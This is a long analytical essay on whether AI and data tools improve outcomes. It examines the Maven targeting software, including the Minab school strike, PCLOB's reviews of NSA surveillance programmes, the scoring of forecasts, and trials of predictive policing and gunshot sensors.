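A researcher could learn more by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and The Intercept calls establishing AI's role across enough cases "nigh impossible". Iraq and Syria don't solve this problem, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia and the number of strikes it aided remains secret.

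The US military may not always know whether AI helped choose a target. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped find targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported that strike. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets.

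The death counts also have weaknesses. Airwars says on its page *US Forces in Somalia* that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The counts for all of the earlier period and about half of the later one therefore rest largely on the Bureau's work, and a change in how thoroughly researchers looked could shift the numbers. It's also often unclear which country carried out a strike. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, broad criteria help to expose covert American strikes but risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States.

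The official count is far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in one strike in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The official count includes no civilian deaths before Maven and two after, which is too few to compare.

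### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT, a California television station. By March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Washington Post (2026).

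*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) sets out Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed, but nobody recorded the change in the main targeting database.

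Several warnings were reportedly missed or ignored before the Minab school strike. Kaine's letter cites reports that one analyst had questioned the site's classification as early as 2019. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report in which investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) draws on CNN, whose three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If CNN's sources are right, the failure at Minab was partly due to people overriding a correct warning from their own software.

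Bloomberg's sources also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter based on the same investigation, adds staffing cuts and a "gutted" civilian-protection office to these causes. Its headline goes further than its text, which lists AI as one of several causes.

How much the AI mattered depends on what would have happened without it. The database was wrong long before the war, and a slower staff using the same record might have bombed the same school. The case against Maven is that analysts used to spend hours on work it does quickly, and one who spent even a few minutes with a recent picture might have seen the playground. Nobody outside the inquiry can say which is more likely. Everything public about its findings comes from officials speaking anonymously, and it isn't clear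 how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

The Pentagon had not published the findings as of 26 November. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official said the later delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. In July, members of Congress called for their release, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

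Minab also shows why an accuracy rate is a poor summary of harm. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the staff's accuracy would have been 99.9%, and more than 150 civilians would still have died.

Since the school strike in Minab, Iran, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source information and now reviews planned targets more strictly before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the military's master databases, which contained the Minab error for years.

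These are changes to the process, and no public figures show how many wrong entries the new flags have caught or how often they are raised on legitimate targets. One easy test would be to run the new version on the target lists from the day before the war and see whether it flags the school. A pass would prove fairly little, because the developers designed the flags with that case in mind, so errors they had never seen would make a better test.

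### The case for speed

Supporters of these tools see speed as an advantage in itself. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The argument is strongest for targets that move. A crew that fires a missile from a truck may be gone in minutes, and a correct decision made after that is useless. Time-critical targeting cells like the one in the Iraq war exist for such cases, where the minutes between detection and strike may be a reasonable surrogate for outcomes.

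The case for speed is much weaker for buildings. For a school on a list that staff drew up before the war, somebody could have taken another hour to look at a new photograph. Commanders may well want to hit hundreds of fixed sites at once, before the enemy can disperse. That is a reason to strike quickly on the day, but it leaves plenty of time to check the sites beforehand.

Supporters also argue that AI can catch errors that people miss. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software could compare every site on a target list with recent images, which no staff is large enough to do by hand, and in Minab the evidence was visible in the images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser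 on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features "so they don't get them".

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the way the software works, because people still validate the AI's labels. Whether they validate them well at the pace of a large campaign has to be measured, and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics questioned this at a hearing in Washington in September. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm in Somalia, but so little is known about which strikes used it that a modest benefit would have been as hard to detect as a modest harm.

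### Thirteen thousand targets

O'Connor counts about 13,000 targets struck by US and Israeli forces in the war's first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for a similar figure, 13,500 American strikes, and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. This leaves hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison, so it is very hard to learn anything about the tool from the campaign alone.

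By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November, almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In Feldstein's view, the targeting systems are mainly meant to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and they do not show whether striking more of them brings success.

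The state of the war shows that the count of targets was a poor measure of progress, since a commander who looked only at that number in March would have thought the war nearly won. It doesn't prove that Maven failed. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which was presumably among their aims, and a slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles to fire at tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended.

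In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and a tool that copies existing routines can repeat those mistakes faster. Lewis thinks checking the result of a decision matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. According to Probasco, Maven already has a place to store assessments of strike damage, so part of the record an evaluator would need may already exist on classified networks.

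## Can tools for intelligence analysis be scored by what they changed?

An air strike leaves damage that people can inspect, but most intelligence analysis produces only a judgement, such as that an armed group is planning an attack. It is much harder to find out what a judgement changed. Officials may have believed it already, or read it and done nothing. If they act on a warning and prevent the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. The records that could settle the question are usually secret.

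An agency can have reviewers with access to classified files judge, case by case, whether a tool made a difference. It can also have analysts state probabilities and then score them against what happened. Case reviews come closer to measuring outcomes, but forecast scores are easier to check.

### The phone-records programme

The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) is one of the most thorough public case reviews, published by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency. It examined a programme under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, not what anyone said. The NSA's tool was an automated database search, not modern AI, but it supported decisions in a similar way, because software produced leads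 and people decided what to do about them.

An NSA analyst who had reasonable grounds to link a phone number to terrorism could look up five years of its calls, then the calls of its contacts, and then the calls of their contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach a million numbers. The NSA passed the numbers it found interesting to the FBI.

The programme's main advantages were speed, historical depth and breadth. A search took moments, while a subpoena could take days or longer. Phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months, and they normally supplied only a number's direct contacts. PCLOB accepted that these capabilities were real and looked for evidence that they had made the country safer.

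Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The intelligence agencies responded with a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which either this programme or a second one, under Section 702 of the surveillance law, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records. The board read classified material on each one and tried to establish what the records had achieved and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. This is a much stricter test than asking whether the records contributed to a success, since a lead that repeats what the FBI already knows can count as a contribution.

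PCLOB sorted the twelve cases by how the records helped. Some cases fit more than one category, so the counts add up to more than twelve.

| Kind of help | Cases | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 | Helped to direct effort, but a weak reason to collect everyone's records |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Nearly always matched what the FBI had found by other means |
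| Ranking urgent leads | 4 | Did not help to disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | The FBI might have found him anyway |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 | |
| Discovering a plot | 0 | |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". Speed, the easiest advantage to demonstrate, brought no tangible benefit in any of the seven cases where the records added or confirmed details.

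Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he realised the authorities were watching him and gave up the plan. The phone records' only concrete result was a new number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already knew about. The FBI did not arrest Medunjanin until four months later, so it is hard to see how getting his number a few days sooner could have mattered.

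The programme's strongest example was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a Somali number that it associated with al-Shabaab and a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated years earlier before closing the case for lack of information. Because of the lead, the FBI changed its decision and reopened the case. In 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board still doubted that the NSA had needed everyone's records, because it had started from one known foreign number and the San Diego number had already come up in other FBI investigations, but it conceded that conventional methods might have taken longer or missed the link.

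### Objections to the "concrete difference" test

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had access to the same evidence but disagreed with the board's assessment of the programme's value. Brand argued that nobody can judge a preventive programme by whether it has already stopped an attack, since it may prove useful only when the next large plot comes. Officials had compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance. The majority replied that it had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

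Brand's objection has some statistical basis. A programme that makes a decisive difference once a decade on average has about a 50% chance of making none in seven years, the period the board reviewed. The programme's record therefore doesn't rule out rare benefits, but it makes frequent ones very unlikely. A programme that made such a difference once a year on average would have only about one chance in 1,000 of going seven years without one. However, people can make Brand's argument for any tool that has not yet helped.

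Supporters also argued that the programme could have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing that they came from the United States. The majority answered that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have had phone companies search for calls to it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but didn't tell the FBI. In the majority's view, a larger database would not have fixed the government's failure to share information it already had.

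Cook thought the majority defined value too narrowly. A tool that helps investigators focus on the most dangerous people, or reassures them that a foreign plot has no American link, is useful even if it never exposes a bomber. This is a fair point, and an agency could measure part of the benefit by recording the hours investigators saved by dropping leads the tool helped them rule out. Cook still agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy, and urged the agencies to develop better measures.

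The agencies chose the twelve cases themselves and picked successes. This makes the board's negative finding more convincing, because the programme looked weak even on its best cases. A fuller review would have included a random sample of all the leads the NSA sent, so that the board could count how many wasted investigators' time. Congress later replaced the programme with a narrower one. According to PCLOB's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022), the NSA stopped collecting records under the replacement in early 2019 and then dismantled the system.

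### A more favourable verdict on Section 702

Unlike the phone-records programme, surveillance under Section 702 targets particular foreigners abroad and collects the content of their calls and emails, with the compelled help of American companies. The same five board members reviewed it a few months later in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) and judged it valuable. They found that information from Section 702 had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases and had supported an existing investigation in about 20 others. These cases led to well over 100 arrests.

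Both reviews cover the subway plot. Section 702 surveillance of the courier in Pakistan produced the emails that exposed Zazi, and PCLOB concluded that the attack might otherwise have succeeded. PCLOB also judged the two programmes differently in the case of Khalid Ouazzani, a Kansas City man whose associates had once begun planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. Section 702 surveillance revealed his link to an extremist in Yemen, while the phone records only repeated what the FBI had found independently. The agencies had listed both programmes as contributors to these successes, so the list did not show that Section 702 had started the investigations while the phone records had added almost nothing.

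The evidence for the favourable verdict is weaker, though. Most of the cases came from the agencies' own list of successes, and most remain classified, so outsiders cannot check them. The board accepted that the government could sometimes have monitored the same foreigners with individual court orders, but thought this would have been slower and covered fewer people. That is plausible, but for most cases there is no public account of what the slower method would have missed. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of attacks prevented, since some of the plots might have failed anyway.

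By 2023 the board was more critical of one use of the programme, searches of the collected messages for information about Americans. IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* quotes the board's conclusion that the country was safer with Section 702 than without it, but also its finding that the government had not shown these searches to be of comparable value. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes the board as reporting that the FBI "struggled" to give examples of the searches' unique value in criminal investigations. An evaluator who looked only at the programme as a whole would have missed the weaker evidence for these searches.

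### From cases to percentages

The latest review relies more on counts. According to PCLOB's staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), 59% of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary written for the president each day, contained NSA information from Section 702 in 2024, and 63% did in 2025. Section 702 also contributed to 24% of all NSA intelligence reports in each year.

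These figures show that analysts use the information, but not that it changed what the president did. Even the gap between 24% and 63% may not mean that analysts favoured reports that used Section 702. If each article drew on four NSA reports chosen at random, about 67% of articles would include at least one such report.

PCLOB also repeats testimony from the director of the CIA that Section 702 information was responsible for 70% of the agency's successes in countering the spread of advanced weapons and 90% of its successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. Interdictions are closer to an outcome than reports are, but the 90% figure leaves out the shipments that weren't stopped. Suppose smugglers sent 1,000 shipments, the CIA helped stop ten of them, and the other 990 got through. The figure would still be 90% if Section 702 information was responsible for nine of the ten.

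The staff describe cases that might pass the 2014 test. In one, Section 702 information led foreign police to people planning an attack on a concert in Europe, and the police arrested them. The public version doesn't explain whether the police would have found them without that information. A classified version with more detail went to the White House, the agencies and Congress.

The 2026 report also had fewer people to challenge it, because the board had only one member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) notes that the board normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business, so no quorum voted on the report. In 2014, readers could compare the majority's reasoning on the phone records with two dissents.

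The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, after Congress and the FBI tightened the rules. PCLOB's staff think the reforms are deterring unnecessary searches, but they worry that paperwork and fear of punishment may also be deterring useful ones. Reviewers could test this by sampling recent investigations in which agents ran no search, running the searches now, and counting how often the results would have changed the investigation. This would intrude on the privacy of the people searched for, so a court or an independent board would probably have to approve it.

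In 2014, PCLOB recommended that the government develop a comprehensive method for assessing how well its counterterrorism programmes work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a method in 2016. In a 2022 follow-up, PCLOB's staff still rated the recommendation as "being implemented". The agencies said they were using the method and that leaders reviewed the results, but they had changed the method without publishing the changes. The staff urged them to publish an updated version and more detail about how they apply it.

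### Scoring forecasts against events

Anyone can score a forecast with a probability and a deadline once the event has happened or failed to happen. The statement that a militia "may attack in the coming months" has neither, so it can't be scored. An analyst could instead write that there is a 70% chance of an attack before 1 March.

A common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores 0.64. Evaluators average the scores over many forecasts because a single forecast can score well by luck.

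Analysts cannot expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is 80%, an analyst who says 80% will score 0.16 on average. An analyst who says 100% or 60% will average 0.20.

A good score means little without a comparison on the same questions. Suppose an agency forecasts coups in 100 countries, and one country has a coup. An analyst who says 1% for every country scores 0.0099, close to a perfect score of 0, but gives no useful warning. A tool that gives a 20% chance to five countries, including the right one, and zero to the rest scores 0.0080. The scores barely differ, yet the tool has cut the list of countries to watch from 100 to five. For rare events, evaluators should therefore also count how many real events a tool flagged and how many false alarms it raised.

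### When better forecasts change nothing

An accurate forecast improves an outcome only if somebody decides differently because of it. Suppose a foreign ministry evacuates an embassy whenever the chance of an attack reaches 20%, and an attack happens. If a new tool raises the forecast from 50% to 90%, the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.01, but the ministry would have evacuated anyway. If the tool raises the forecast from 15% to 25%, the score improves only from 0.72 to 0.56, which is still poor, but the ministry now evacuates the staff before the attack.

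The Brier score can penalise the most useful warnings. Say analysts put the chance of an attack on the embassy at 70%, the ministry doubles the guard, and the attackers give up. The forecast scores 0.49. If the ministry had ignored the warning and the attack had gone ahead, the forecast would have got a better score, 0.09. Analysts can avoid this by forecasting what will happen if nobody acts, but then they cannot score the forecast if someone does act. Scores are most trustworthy for events that the forecast's readers cannot influence, such as a foreign election, but those are often the events whose outcome a forecast is least likely to change.

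The same gap exists for AI assistants that search, summarise or draft for analysts. The numbers of users, reports produced and hours saved are output measures. Reviewers examining cases as in 2014 would look for assessments that changed because the assistant found something the analyst would otherwise have missed. An agency could also have analysts answer the same forecasting questions with and without the assistant and compare their Brier scores. To learn whether the better assessments affected decisions, it could ask officials to write down what they intend to do before and after reading an assessment.

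## Do prediction and detection tools help police reduce crime?

Policing is easier to evaluate than intelligence, because victims report many burglaries and shootings whether or not a tool predicted them. Researchers have used those reports to test three kinds of tool: software that forecasts where crime will happen, lists of people at high risk of violence, and sensors that detect gunfire. Most studies found no clear fall in crime. The trials of place forecasts were too small to detect a realistic benefit, so they are much less informative than the main comparisons of gunshot sensors, which drew on years of data from whole cities.

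### Forecasting where crime will happen

Crime clusters in a small share of streets, and extra police attention there often works. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) cite a review in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* that reported noteworthy falls in crime and disorder for 80% of police interventions at such "hot spots". Forecasting software is meant to choose these places better and update them often, so that the same patrols prevent more crime. A trial that compares software-guided patrols with normal policing can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the patrols. To learn what the software adds, researchers have to compare patrols guided by it with patrols guided by the maps that police already use.

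The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first published randomised trial of predictive policing in 2012, and the research institute RAND evaluated it in 2014. The department's analysts divided the city into squares 400 feet on a side, estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month, and marked every square above 40% on a map. The department sorted six districts into two groups by crime level, then drew lots within each group to choose three districts that would get the maps. Officers in those districts worked overtime in the marked squares. The other three districts also ran overtime operations against property crime, but sent officers to places where crimes had recently clustered.

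From June to December, each forecast district had about 40 fewer property crimes than in the same months of 2011, while each comparison district had about 24 fewer. The difference of 16 crimes amounts to a reduction of about 5%. Its standard error was 54 crimes, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of more than a third to a rise of more than a quarter.

The districts also didn't carry out the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set tactics, and overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month in the summer to about 400 from September. In two districts under the same command, crime fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. RAND rightly treats this result as exploratory. Crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years, and crime in those two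 districts kept falling in September and October, after most of the overtime had ended.

The forecasts may have given officers little new information. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND's observers heard officers respond to a new map by saying they already knew where the hot spots were.

### The 7.4% in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested an algorithm against human analysts. The algorithm borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in box n at time t as

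λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the box's long-run rate and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, each at its own time tᵢ. Every crime raises the expected rate for a while, and the boost fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime triggers θ more.

The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes per shift, each 150 by 150 metres, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The maps looked identical, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. The trial randomised 510 days in all, so the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions.

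The algorithm predicted where crime would happen more accurately than the analysts did. On days when officers patrolled its boxes, 4.2% of the targeted crimes (burglary, car theft and theft from cars) happened inside them, compared with 2.2% inside the analysts' boxes on the days when officers patrolled those.

The trial's best-known result is that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4% compared with having no such patrols. Mohler and colleagues related each day's crimes to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. On days when the algorithm chose the boxes, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division than the 58 they would expect without these patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, wrongly describes the 7.4% as the gain over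 patrols guided by analysts.

On the analysts' days, the fall per minute was about half as large and not statistically significant. This does not show that the algorithm did better because, going by the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap this large between the two estimates more than 40% of the time.

The time officers spent in the boxes was not randomised either. They went there when they had no calls to answer. Busy days leave less time for patrols and may also bring more burglaries, so crime could be lower when patrol time is higher even if the patrols prevented nothing.

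The random draw allows a simpler comparison of total crime on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Foothill division had 346 crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analysts' 62 days. Southwest had 981 and 986, with 117 days of each. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day under the algorithm and 8.9 under the analyst. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days, but chance alone could move that figure by six percentage points either way. The result is consistent with no difference, and also with the advantage of about four points that the patrol-time estimates imply.

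The algorithm was unlikely to reduce crime much more than the analysts did, because raising the share of crimes inside the boxes from 2.2% to 4.2% still leaves about 96% outside them. It could do so only if officers in a box also deterred crime well beyond it. The saving in labour is more certain, since the analysts spent between an hour and a half and two hours a day choosing boxes and the algorithm ran by itself.

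Two of the seven researchers co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts, and three others sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces that took part. The researchers still published enough data for others to make the comparison above.

### Marked cars in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. Each day in the summer of 2015, the forecasting program HunchLab picked three squares, 500 feet on a side, in each participating Philadelphia police district. The researchers sorted 20 districts into five blocks of four similar districts, then randomly assigned the four districts in each block to different groups. In the first group, officers were told about the squares at roll call. In the second, a marked police car also patrolled the squares for an eight-hour shift, and in the third, an unmarked car did.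 The fourth group worked as usual without the software. The experiment targeted property crime for three months. The researchers then randomized the districts again and targeted violent crime for another three months.

With marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower than in the comparison districts, with a 95% interval from 73% lower to 78% higher. The other two treatments made little difference, with property crime an estimated 11% and 13% higher than under normal policing. Violent crime was higher in the districts with marked cars and in those with roll-call briefings, but the counts were very small. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* describes the increase under roll-call briefings as statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report that it was not.

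Even a well-established fall of 31% would not have shown that the software worked. No district got an extra marked car without a forecast, so the car alone could have caused the whole fall.

The fall would also be small in absolute terms. The areas the software picked in the five comparison districts had 68 property crimes in three months, so a 31% fall would prevent about 21. Five cars on eight-hour shifts for 90 days would have spent about 170 hours on patrol for each crime prevented, or fewer hours if the benefit lasted into the evening, as another uncertain estimate suggests. The cars were taken off ordinary duties, so calls elsewhere may have waited longer.

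| Trial | What the lottery assigned | Compared with | Estimated change in crime | Range the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport | 6 districts | Patrols guided by ordinary crime maps | 5% lower | 36% lower to 27% higher |
| Los Angeles | 510 days | Patrols guided by analysts | 1% lower | 7% lower to 5% higher |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | 20 districts, five per treatment | Normal policing | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher |

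The Shreveport and Los Angeles figures are calculated from the published counts and standard errors.

### Why a 30% fall can mean so little

The Philadelphia trial was too small to show either that predictive policing cuts burglary by a third or that it failed.

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and statisticians usually aim for 80% or more. RAND put the power of the Shreveport trial at between 10% and 30%, and calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect it reliably. Suppose the power was 20% and a police chief gave the programme a 50% chance of working before the trial. The trial would find no significant effect 80% of the time if the programme works and about 95% of the time if it doesn't, so that result should lower the chief's estimate only from 50% to about 46%.

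Few crimes happen in a small square during a single shift, so a trial can easily miss a real reduction. In Philadelphia, a comparison district had no property crime during the shift about 40% of the time. With 68 crimes in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a fall of roughly 40%. Detecting a fall of 10% would take around 1,400 crimes in each group, or about five years' worth at that rate, and accounting for differences between districts would raise the number further.

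Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, examined four alternative designs for the Philadelphia trial, which the Pope's visit to the city had separated into two phases. The only design with acceptable statistical power used larger patrol areas, which they point out would also bring more residents under police scrutiny. They also took a new graphical analysis as a sign that the marked cars probably reduced property crime across whole districts. In the original article, the research team had judged the effect probably too small to do so. The data were thin enough that the same team could reasonably lean either way.

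HunchLab's developer sold it in 2018 to the company behind ShotSpotter, which renamed it ShotSpotter Missions.

### Lists of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at very high risk of gun violence. An algorithm had scored people with arrest records by their links to homicide victims. People arrested with someone who was later killed had a first-degree link to that victim, and people arrested with one of the victim's co-arrestees had a second-degree link. More links raised the score, and recent links counted for more. Police staff then adjusted the selection.

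*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND study, followed the people on the list for a year. The department would not randomise, so the researchers compared them with 17,754 other people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrest history and risk score.

The study did not find that people on the list were less likely to be shot or killed. Their estimated odds of being shot were 20% lower than in the comparison group, but the uncertainty runs from about 63% lower to 75% higher, so the study could not have detected a moderate benefit. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. However, the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the analysis as if the list had started several months earlier, so the decline began before the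 list did.

The only clear difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. Even after weighting, people on the list had higher average risk scores (269 against 209), and the researchers could only adjust for this statistically. Officers had more contact with people on the list, but this did not explain the extra arrests. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list helped police find people to arrest but did not protect anyone on it, and police may also have missed shooters who were not on it.

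Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list, so even a programme that saved all three would have cut homicides by less than 1%.

The list also came with no specific guidance on what commanders should do about the people on it. Most commanders just told officers to make contact with them, and more than two-thirds of the district presentations that the researchers watched at the department's crime-statistics meetings did not mention the list. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, told ABC7 Chicago about a reviewer's comment that if you just hand out such a list, "no one should be surprised there wasn't a lot of results".

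The developers improved the algorithm and reported that 29% of the 400 people whom a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The police then used accuracy as their evidence of success. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) relays their claim, which nobody had independently verified, that three out of four people shot in Chicago that year were on a list that had grown to more than 1,000 names. Even if the claim was right, it showed only that the list identified people in danger. The police had flagged each of those victims but had not managed to protect them. An alderman told ABC7 that the approach worked because taking one person off the street "probably" cut down on guns and crime in that neighbourhood, but murders in the city were rising at the time.

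### Gunshot sensors

The evidence on gunshot sensors is stronger. More than 160 American cities and towns were using ShotSpotter by 2024. Its alerts reach the police without a call, and they give a more precise location than a caller who heard a bang nearby.

Cities put gunshot sensors in the neighbourhoods with the most gunfire, so comparing those areas with the rest of a city would make the sensors look harmful. Shootings in the worst areas also tend to fall after a bad year, so a before-and-after comparison would make the sensors look helpful. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by matching areas with sensors to similar areas without them, using more than 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City. George Mohler also worked on the Los Angeles trial.

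*Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology* studies Chicago, which switched on its sensors in 11 phases. For each phase, the researchers combined areas without sensors into a comparison area that had matched the area with sensors before the switch-on, then tracked both afterwards. The sensors had no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other serious gun crimes or emergency calls about gunfire.

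The number of people shot did not fall in Kansas City either, but Piza (2024) reports in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* that emergency calls about gunfire did. Residents may have called less because there was less gunfire or because they expected the sensors to alert police, so calls are a poor proxy for shootings.

Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire but doesn't reduce crime* quotes Piza as saying that the sensors detect gunfire sooner and get officers to the scene faster. Officers also collected more bullets and casings in Kansas City and recovered more guns in Chicago. But police did not solve a larger share of fatal or non-fatal shootings in either city. Piza said that "none of those procedural benefits translated to any public safety gains".

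Gunshot sensors could deter people from shooting if they made getting caught more likely. The closest measure of that is the share of shootings police solved, which did not change, so it's not surprising that shootings didn't either. Police can learn something about the gun from a shell casing, but they still have to connect the gun to a person, usually with a witness's help.

In *The effect of gunshot detection technology on evidence collection and case clearance*, Piza, Arietti and colleagues (2023) also found that Kansas City officers were more likely to class a report of gunfire as unfounded in the area with sensors than in a comparison group weighted to resemble it. An unfounded report, where officers find nothing, isn't always false, since a shooter may pick up the casings or fire from a moving car, but officers have to respond either way.

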